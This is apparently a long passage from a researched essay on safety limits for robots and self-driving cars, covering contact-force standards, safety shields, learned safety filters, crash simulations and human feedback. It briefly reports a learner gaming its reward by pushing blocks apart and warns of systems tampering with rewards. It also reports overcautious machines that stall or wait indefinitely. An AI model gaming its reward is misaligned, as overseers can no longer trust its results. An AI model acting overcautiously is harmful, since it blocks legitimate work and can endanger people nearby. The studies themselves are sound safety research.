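The limits are based largely on a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults with an algometer, a device that measures the force at which a person first reports pain. Pain usually starts before injury, so the limits include a safety margin. The study covered only slow, sustained pressure. Because tissue tolerates a brief load better, the specification doubles the limits for impacts shorter than half a second, except on the face, forehead and skull.

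Other studies have measured actual impacts. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men at 15 places on the body, three times each. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* tested only 11 people, all men because its funder wanted to exclude differences between the sexes, and turned away applicants with clotting disorders or past injuries. A factory's workforce may well include women and people who bruise easily.

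To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body part as a spring between two masses. The highest permitted speed is

*v* = (*F* ÷ √*k*) × √(1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂)

where *F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, *m*₁ is the part of the robot's mass that takes effect in the impact, and *m*₂ is the same for the person.

In an invented example, the limit is 200 newtons, the stiffness is 40,000 newtons per metre and both masses are 4 kilograms. The robot may then move at up to 0.71 metres per second. If a table traps the person's hand so that it can't recoil, 1/*m*₂ becomes zero and the maximum speed falls to 0.5 metres per second. The limit for sustained force, which is half as high, also applies and reduces the maximum speed to 0.25 metres per second.

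### What the contact limits cost

A robot that can't tell which body part it might hit has to assume the worst, usually a face. Zanella and colleagues calculated what this means for one common robot arm without a tool:

| Body part | Robot knows the body part, and the person can recoil | Robot knows the body part, but could trap it | Robot knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand or fingers | 2.21 m/s | 0.31 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
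| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 0.42 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

The first column also uses a more exact estimate of the robot's effective mass. The other two use the specification's simple approximation, which is usually more cautious.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, measured the effect on a robot's work. They recorded six people stacking blocks, solving puzzles, driving screws and assembling parts next to a stationary robot. They then simulated how much of its planned movement the robot would have completed under several safety methods:

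| Method | Share of full-speed movement completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever someone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still avoids contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, which slows the robot to suit each possible contact | 92.6% |

The people in the recordings couldn't react to a moving robot, but a test with a real robot gave similar results for the last two methods, 55.9% and 93.7%.

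All four methods apply limits that people fixed in advance. SARA shield loses so little output because it tracks the person and calculates whether the arm could trap them. Much of the output lost to caution is therefore lost because information is missing, and engineers can reduce that loss without letting the robot discover its limit by hitting someone. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2024) also reports a productivity gain of more than 45% on a mock pick-and-place task, achieved by calculating the likely impact force for each part of the robot instead of using one contact threshold for its whole surface.

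### When people switch safeguards off

A safety limit stops protecting people when someone disables it. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey by Germany's statutory accident insurer, the DGUV, which questioned 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals. Respondents estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% on which the bypass was permanent. A permanent bypass also endangers workers who don't know about it.

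The answers suggest that people mostly defeat safeguards when they get in the way of work. Respondents most often named fault-finding (63.3%), setting up (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%). These tasks often require someone to watch a moving part closely, which a guard may prevent. About 45% said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, while 15% said this of devices such as light barriers, which hinder work less.

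About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident that a bypass had caused, and EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes roughly 10,000 injuries a year to bypassing. However, the survey covers machinery in general, and its percentages are estimates by people who chose to take part, so they don't show how often people override a collaborative robot's limits.

One reply is that the safeguard should suit the task. A machine with a slow, safe mode for fault-finding gives a technician less reason to bypass the guard. Managers also influence bypassing. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines had bypassed safeguards in companies where managers tolerated it, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Causation may partly run the other way, since managers whose machines are awkward to use may have more reason to tolerate bypassing.

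### When caution creates a hazard

An overcautious machine can endanger people who expect it to behave normally. If a car stops in moving traffic to avoid a danger its software has predicted, the car behind may hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that very defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. They give the example of a car that changes lanes only if nobody else will have to adjust. In heavy traffic, it could wait indefinitely.

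There is little direct evidence that this causes crashes. Unexpected braking could explain some of the rear-end collisions that dominated Waymo's early record in Phoenix, but so could drivers following too closely.

Stopping isn't always right for a robot either, because an arm that stops on top of someone's hand may keep the hand trapped. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) therefore tests an alternative in which the robot moves away after contact.

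A fixed limit can require a suitable response instead of always requiring a stop. RSS, for example, requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. A limit that causes some extra minor collisions may still be worthwhile if it prevents deaths, but whoever sets it should count both the collisions caused and the deaths prevented.

### Outside the conditions the authors imagined

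A fixed limit can also be too loose, and this may not show up in the machine's own records. The 2024 draft revision of ISO 10218 includes a reduced-speed mode in which any contact counts as safe if the robot moves at less than 0.25 metres per second. Thumm and colleagues object that this rule fails for heavy robots and sharp tools.

The robot in the paper's collision tests had an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, so at 0.25 metres per second it carries about 0.13 joules of energy. The paper's limit is 0.49 joules for a blunt contact with a hand, but only 0.02 joules for a sharp edge that traps the hand. The robot could therefore exceed the sharp-edge limit more than sixfold while its speed log showed no violation.

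Zanella and colleagues found a similar weakness in the formula for trapped body parts. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force when a robot might trap someone, but still calculates the speed limit as if the person could recoil. That limit may be too high, especially for the neck, arms and hands. The simple estimate of the robot's mass is usually cautious, but it is too low in some positions of the robot's arm.

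Supporters of fixed limits can reply that a published standard states where it applies. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 excludes medical robots, explosive atmospheres and extreme climates, among other things. According to ISO (2025), it also doesn't cover places the public can enter, such as a grocery shop during opening hours. A buyer can read these exclusions before installing the robot, whereas a learned limit may come without such a list. The new edition also requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

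This helps only if someone checks the list and corrects the limits when new evidence appears. ISO/TS 15066 acknowledges that its contact limits are based on little data and may need revision. Researchers have since published better measurements, yet the 2025 standard kept the 2016 values.

### A fixed limit around a learner

Engineers can combine the two approaches by letting a machine learn freely inside a limit that it can't change. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target while a person worked at the same table. A safety filter, which they call a shield, checked the arm's movements:

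1. Every 200 milliseconds, the learner proposes where the arm should go next.
2. The shield plans a movement towards that position, followed by an emergency stop.
3. It calculates all the space that the arm could occupy before it stops, and all the space that the person could reach in the same time if no joint moves faster than 2 metres per second.
4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm makes the next small part of the movement. If they do, it carries out the last emergency stop that passed the check.

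The shield repeats the check every 4 milliseconds. Since the arm starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop, it should never be moving when it touches someone.

Without the shield, the learner had a dangerous collision in about 20% of its attempts, which would be roughly 1,200 collisions over the 6,000 attempts in training. With the shield, it had none. Both versions eventually reached about 65% of their targets. In most of the shielded failures, the person was blocking the way or walked into the stationary arm, a contact the researchers counted as safe.

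In a second experiment, the person stood in the arm's most direct path. The unshielded learner still collided in about a quarter of attempts late in training and never learned to reach the target, while the shielded one learned to go around the person. Collisions ended an attempt early, so preventing them also gave the learner more useful experience. These results came from one recorded human movement, with its starting time and position varied, so they provide little evidence about how the learner would perform around other people.

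The guarantee depends on the assumed speed of 2 metres per second. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the shield allows for a person moving up to 60 centimetres in that time. Someone who stumbles and throws out an arm may move further. SafeOpt expands its safe set as measurements arrive, and a learned safety filter can adjust to new data, but this shield's assumed speed stays the same however long the robot works.

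The later SARA shield permits contact below the energy limits instead of requiring a full stop. Thumm and colleagues tested it with a real robot arm that pressed tools of four shapes against a force sensor set to imitate five parts of the body. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. But the researchers entered the imaginary person's position by hand, so the tests did not show whether a camera would have located a real person in time.

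A shield can also make a robot brake abruptly, which is uncomfortable for people nearby and hard on the machine. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) first tried penalising the learner for each emergency stop. A small penalty had no effect, and one ten times larger made the learner neglect its task to avoid stops, like the lunar lander that stayed in the air. A better method was to check each proposed action in advance and replace it if it would probably lead to an emergency stop. The shield still ran after this check, so a poor replacement could waste time but not make the robot unsafe.

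Engineers can still use data from operation inside a fixed limit to improve that limit. The shield's sensors already track how people move, so engineers could log how often someone exceeded the assumed speed and how often the robot stopped for a person who never came near. After a review, they could use those records to tighten or relax the limit in the next version, but the robot could not relax it by itself.

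## Learning the limit from recorded data, simulation and questions

Engineers can improve on a worst-case guess with evidence about where a machine becomes unsafe, and that evidence doesn't have to come from live use. They can train a safety filter on recordings, test the machine in a simulation, or show people what it might do and ask whether that would be safe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the main reason to try this, which is that a machine that learns by exploring risks breaking its safety limits during training. Learning from an existing dataset avoids that risk because the machine doesn't have to act while it learns.

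### Safety filters trained on recordings

Some limits are easy to recognise but hard to write down. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm picking up an open bag of Skittles. Anyone can see a spill in a camera image, but it is very hard to list the movements that cause one. A spill can also become unavoidable before it happens. If the robot pulls the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next.

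Their method learns such a limit in three steps:

1. A neural network called a world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and learns to predict how an action will change it.
2. A classifier learns from labelled images to give safe states a positive score and failures a negative one.
3. A reinforcement learning program tries out actions inside the world model, without moving the robot, and works out a safety value for each state.

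The safety value is the lower of the classifier's score for the present state and the best safety value that any action can reach next. Suppose nothing has spilled yet and the present score is 0.8, but the three possible actions lead to states with values of −0.6, −0.3 and −0.1. The best of these is −0.1, so the present state also has a value of −0.1. A negative value means the robot can no longer avoid the failure. Many other methods limit the expected total penalty over a whole run, so one very bad moment can go unnoticed among many good ones.

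The filter allows a proposed action if the predicted state's safety value is high enough. Otherwise, the robot takes the action with the best safety value. Nakamura and colleagues report that this reduced safety violations by 63.6% in a robot trained by imitation. A person steering the real arm could also pull the Skittles bag around freely, while the filter corrected movements that would have caused a spill. But they point out that even a perfectly calculated safety value is reliable only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

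### Steering away from unfamiliar states

A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that had to stay out of a rectangular area. None of the recordings showed a car inside the area. When the world model simulated driving into it, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive in.

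The UNISafe filter counts unfamiliar states as failures. It detects these states using several small networks that learn to predict the next state from the same recordings, each from different starting values. Their predictions tend to match where there is plenty of data and differ where there is little. The filter ignores randomness that all the networks predict, because a bouncing object's motion stays hard to predict however many examples there are.

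The researchers used held-back recordings to decide how much disagreement is too much. In their main experiment, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of the steps in a new run resembling the recordings will count as familiar. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect every unfamiliar state.

The experiment used a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull a block out of a tower and put it on top without knocking the tower down. The world model learned from 720 runs: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 runs of random movements that never touched the tower. The researchers then replayed 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse and let a filter override the recorded actions. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with a filter that ignored uncertainty. With only 50 replays, UNISafe's true failure rate could plausibly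 be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

The tower also had the same arrangement of blocks throughout. Seo and colleagues say that the filter would be unreliable with an entirely different tower, although it could detect that the tower was unfamiliar. They added a rule that the robot stops and asks for a person if even the filter's own fallback action leads somewhere unfamiliar.

In a simulated task, a robot had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three. One robot, trained by imitation, failed in 44% of attempts without a filter and in 15% with UNISafe, but UNISafe also raised the share of attempts that ran out of time from 4% to 28%. With the filter that did not account for uncertainty, the robot failed in 51% of attempts, so a filter that relies on a poor model can be worse than none.

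### Where the recorded failures came from

A robot that learns from recorded failures may not have to fail in live use, but someone has to produce the recordings first. Seo and colleagues recorded 90 Jenga failures on the real robot. Those failures did little harm because they could rebuild the tower each time, but no company could collect pedestrian collisions this way to train a filter.

Seo and colleagues tested how many failures a filter needs in its training data. They trained it on 1,000 expert runs by a simulated car, none of which failed, and added different numbers of random runs, some of which failed. Accuracy in this table is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that the filter classified correctly, so 50% is no better than guessing.

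| Random runs added | Share of recorded states that were failures | Accuracy, ignoring uncertainty | Accuracy, using uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

Uncertainty mattered most when there were few recorded failures and made no difference once there were plenty. An accuracy of 84% without any failures is encouraging, but the expert runs were unusually informative because the researchers generated them using the car's true safety limit, which let the car drive up to the limit and turn away. Careful human operators would probably stay further back, so their recordings would contain less information about where the limit is.

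### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement between networks is only an indirect sign of error. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a simulated car whose world model was trained on 1,500 ordinary runs. They then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the recordings. All the networks had learned the normal speed from the same data, so their predictions still agreed. UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

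After each action, their own filter measures the distance between the state the world model predicted and the state the camera shows. It uses these errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and acts on the lowest safety value it can find within that radius. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once, the radius grew, and the car turned away in time.

The size of the radius depends on an allowed miss rate, the share of errors that may fall outside the radius, which starts at 20%. Each error outside the radius lowers the allowed rate by 4 percentage points, which tends to widen the next radius, and each error inside raises it by 1 point. Four errors inside therefore offset one outside, which keeps the long-run miss rate close to one in five. A cap taken from earlier recordings stops the radius from growing so large that the filter accounts for absurd outcomes.

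The hardware test used a robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Operators had recorded 500 runs by remote control, 150 of them failures. For the test, Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed runs with each of four filters under three conditions, which makes 480 runs:

- Under ordinary conditions, every filter rescued a good number of the runs that would otherwise have failed.
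- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe still rescued many runs, while the other two rescued very few.
- When the camera images arrived about two-thirds of a second late, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many runs as the new one.

UNISafe had the fewest failures in one part of a separate simulation, in which the arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. But it often counted harmless states as unfamiliar, and the arm stalled. The training data also contained many failures (1,286 of 3,000 scripted runs), though these were simulated and caused no real damage.

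Cao and Bansal say that their filter reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. It can help only if a prediction goes wrong before the harm occurs. If the slippery zone had begun right in front of the obstacle, the car would have had no time to turn.

A filter can also fail because the world model discards information when it compresses an image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe and an unsafe state can end up with the same latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. For example, if the compressed image doesn't record whether a mug is full, the filter must either treat every mug as if it were full of hot coffee or allow movements that will spill coffee from the full ones.

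### Replaying real crashes

Simulated driving lets engineers study collisions without causing any. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in and around Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was operating. They replaced one of the vehicles with a simulation of Waymo's software. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its self driving cars could have prevented fatal crashes*, they ran 91 simulations in total, because many of the crashes involved two vehicles and they tried the software in each role.

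When the software replaced the driver who started the conflict, it avoided every crash and never needed an emergency manoeuvre. It prevented an estimated 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) adds that the software avoided or reduced the severity of every crash except those in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

The 82% is better evidence of the software's ability than the perfect result in the first role, because the software had to respond to somebody else's mistake. Many fatal crashes begin when someone speeds, drives drunk or runs a red light, so a car that obeys the law would avoid starting them even if its software were mediocre in other ways.

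A newer study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), compares Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the road. In the 16 conflicts that the simulated cars entered, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model driver reduced it by 84%. The remaining risk was therefore less than half as large with the software (7% against 16%). Sixteen conflicts is a small sample, and the researchers work for Waymo.

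Both studies draw on crashes that human drivers had. They can show whether Waymo's software avoids human mistakes, but they provide little evidence about mistakes that only the software makes. A version that drove past stopped school buses could have got a perfect score unless one of the reconstructed crashes involved a stopped bus.

### Simulating events the fleet has never met

A reconstruction also becomes unreliable if the simulated car strays far from the original route, because no camera recorded what it would see there. Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator in February that generates the missing views. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and adapted it to produce laser measurements of distance as well as camera images. Engineers can control it in three ways:

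- They can send the car along a different route from the one in the recording, for instance to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.
- They can move other road users, change the road layout or set the traffic lights.
- They can describe the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words.

Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. The simulator can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded at the same place.

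The software may behave differently in the simulator than on a real road. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Engineers can check a simulation of ordinary driving by comparing it with a recording of the same drive. They may have no recording of a rare event such as an encounter with an elephant, so the simulator is hardest to check for the situations in which it would be most useful.

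Liu and colleagues' independent study of another traffic simulator, at junctions in Leeds, gives an idea of how large the gap can be. The simulated near-misses were fairly realistic, but the crash counts were far off, probably because the simulator had hardly any crashes to learn from. A simulator trained on a wider range of videos may do better, but most road videos don't show crashes either.

More simulated driving does not close this gap. If a car drove 10,000 simulated flooded roads without a failure, the 3/*n* rule would put its failure rate below 0.03%, but only for floods as the simulator depicts them. If real water reflects laser light differently from simulated water, all 10,000 runs share the same error.

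Someone also has to choose what to simulate. Waymo's announcement in February showed a simulated suburban street under flood water, yet in May the company had to recall its cars over flooded roads. Waymo hasn't said whether it had simulated such roads, but being able to simulate a flood evidently didn't prevent the problem.

### Asking people about hypothetical behaviour

People can also judge behaviour that has never happened. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a learner that invents short sequences of actions and asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It first learns a model of its surroundings, then looks for four kinds of sequence:

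- ones on which several copies of its reward model disagree
- ones that it rates highly, in case the user doesn't
- ones that it rates as very bad, to collect examples of danger
- ones unlike anything the user has labelled so far.

Each search maximises

usefulness of the question + λ × how realistic the sequence is

where λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is too low, the user may not understand what the sequence shows. If it is too high, the learner asks only about ordinary events.

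In one test, the learner had to reach a goal on a map with a trap in the far corner. It trained near the goal, where it would rarely have encountered the trap, and then had to start from the trap's corner. The learner could ask about any place on the map, so it found out about the trap without going there. It classified 100% of the unsafe states correctly and never entered the trap. Learners that asked only about places they had visited got caught in 75% of attempts.

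The user in these tests was a program that always gave the right answer. Reddy and colleagues collected the data for the model through random movements, and they acknowledge that this stage may enter unsafe states. They argue that this risk is acceptable if many later tasks can reuse the model.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried the same idea with real people. The software had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform while trying not to fall, and the software built its model from recordings of them. One contractor then spent ten hours watching video clips the model had generated and drawing a curve for each to show how good or bad every moment was.

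This study directly compares the number of crossings with and without the preparation. An ordinary reinforcement learning program fell off the edge more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. The prepared software had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them mistakes that the contractors made while exploring. The researchers had not tried very hard to prevent those mistakes, so a more careful team could probably have got close to zero. The prepared software was safer but ate only two apples on average, while the ordinary program ate all three.

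Rahtz and colleagues also discarded every recording that contained a fall and retrained the software. It was about as safe as before, so in this case the training did not require any falls. The contractor could see the edge getting closer in the clips and mark those moments as bad. This works only if danger is visible in advance. The researchers give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous.

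In a second version of the task, the distance between two blocks determined the software's reward. The ordinary program pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and barely did the task. Only the software that had learned from people's judgements could do the task, because the contractors had marked contact with the blocks as bad. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems might tamper with their rewards in ways that people cannot recognise.

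### Hazards that nobody thought of

All three methods depend on what people already know, but they can still reveal a hazard nobody had thought of. Waymo's school bus fault is a useful test of this because it came from an unforeseen combination of familiar things.

Waymo could have found the fault in simulation, without guessing its cause, by running the new software through recorded encounters with stopped school buses and counting every early departure as a failure. Questions about hypothetical behaviour could also have revealed it, because this method searches for actions that the learner rates highly and a person might not. Most reviewers would have objected to a clip of a car driving past children as they got off a bus. A filter that flags unfamiliar situations might well have missed the fault, because cars pass parked buses every day.

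The slippery zone is a much harder case, and the filter that checked for unfamiliar states missed it. A simulation would have included it only if someone had thought to vary the car's grip on the road. Asking people wouldn't have helped either, because the world model would have generated a clip of the car moving at its usual speed and clearing the obstacle. A reviewer would correctly call that clip safe, and the car would still crash. All three methods are weak against a change in the world that is missing from their data and that the sensors can't detect beforehand.

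Questions have the further weakness that people give wrong answers, as Waymo's remote assistant did on East Oltorf Street.

### Correcting the filter during use

Since offline learning can miss such changes, several designs allow a small correction in live use. Cao and Bansal's filter keeps the safety value it learned offline and adjusts only how cautiously the robot applies it. This adjustment can happen before the robot fails, as long as the robot's predictions go wrong early enough.

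*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user correct the filter by giving it a picture of something that must not happen. In one example, a robot sweeps objects across a table. The user wants a certain area kept clear on one occasion, but on another wants the robot to collect objects there and avoid a different area. The filter compares each predicted state with the picture and treats anything too similar as a failure. It needs no retraining for this because it was originally trained to avoid many different images from its recordings. An operator could therefore respond to a near-miss within minutes by supplying a picture of what nearly happened, provided that a camera can see it and the world model can represent it.

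Even a filter that works well can push the robot off its usual path and into situations its training never covered, where it may be unable to finish the job. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by showing the robot several routes to the goal, such as curving round to the left or right, instead of recording the same movement many times. The total number of recordings stayed the same. With obstacles in the way and a filter to prevent collisions, up to 90% of attempts were both safe and successful, compared with none for the standard robot. The extra routes did not require recordings of collisions or even of obstacles, so people could prepare the robot for its filter's corrections without putting anything at risk.
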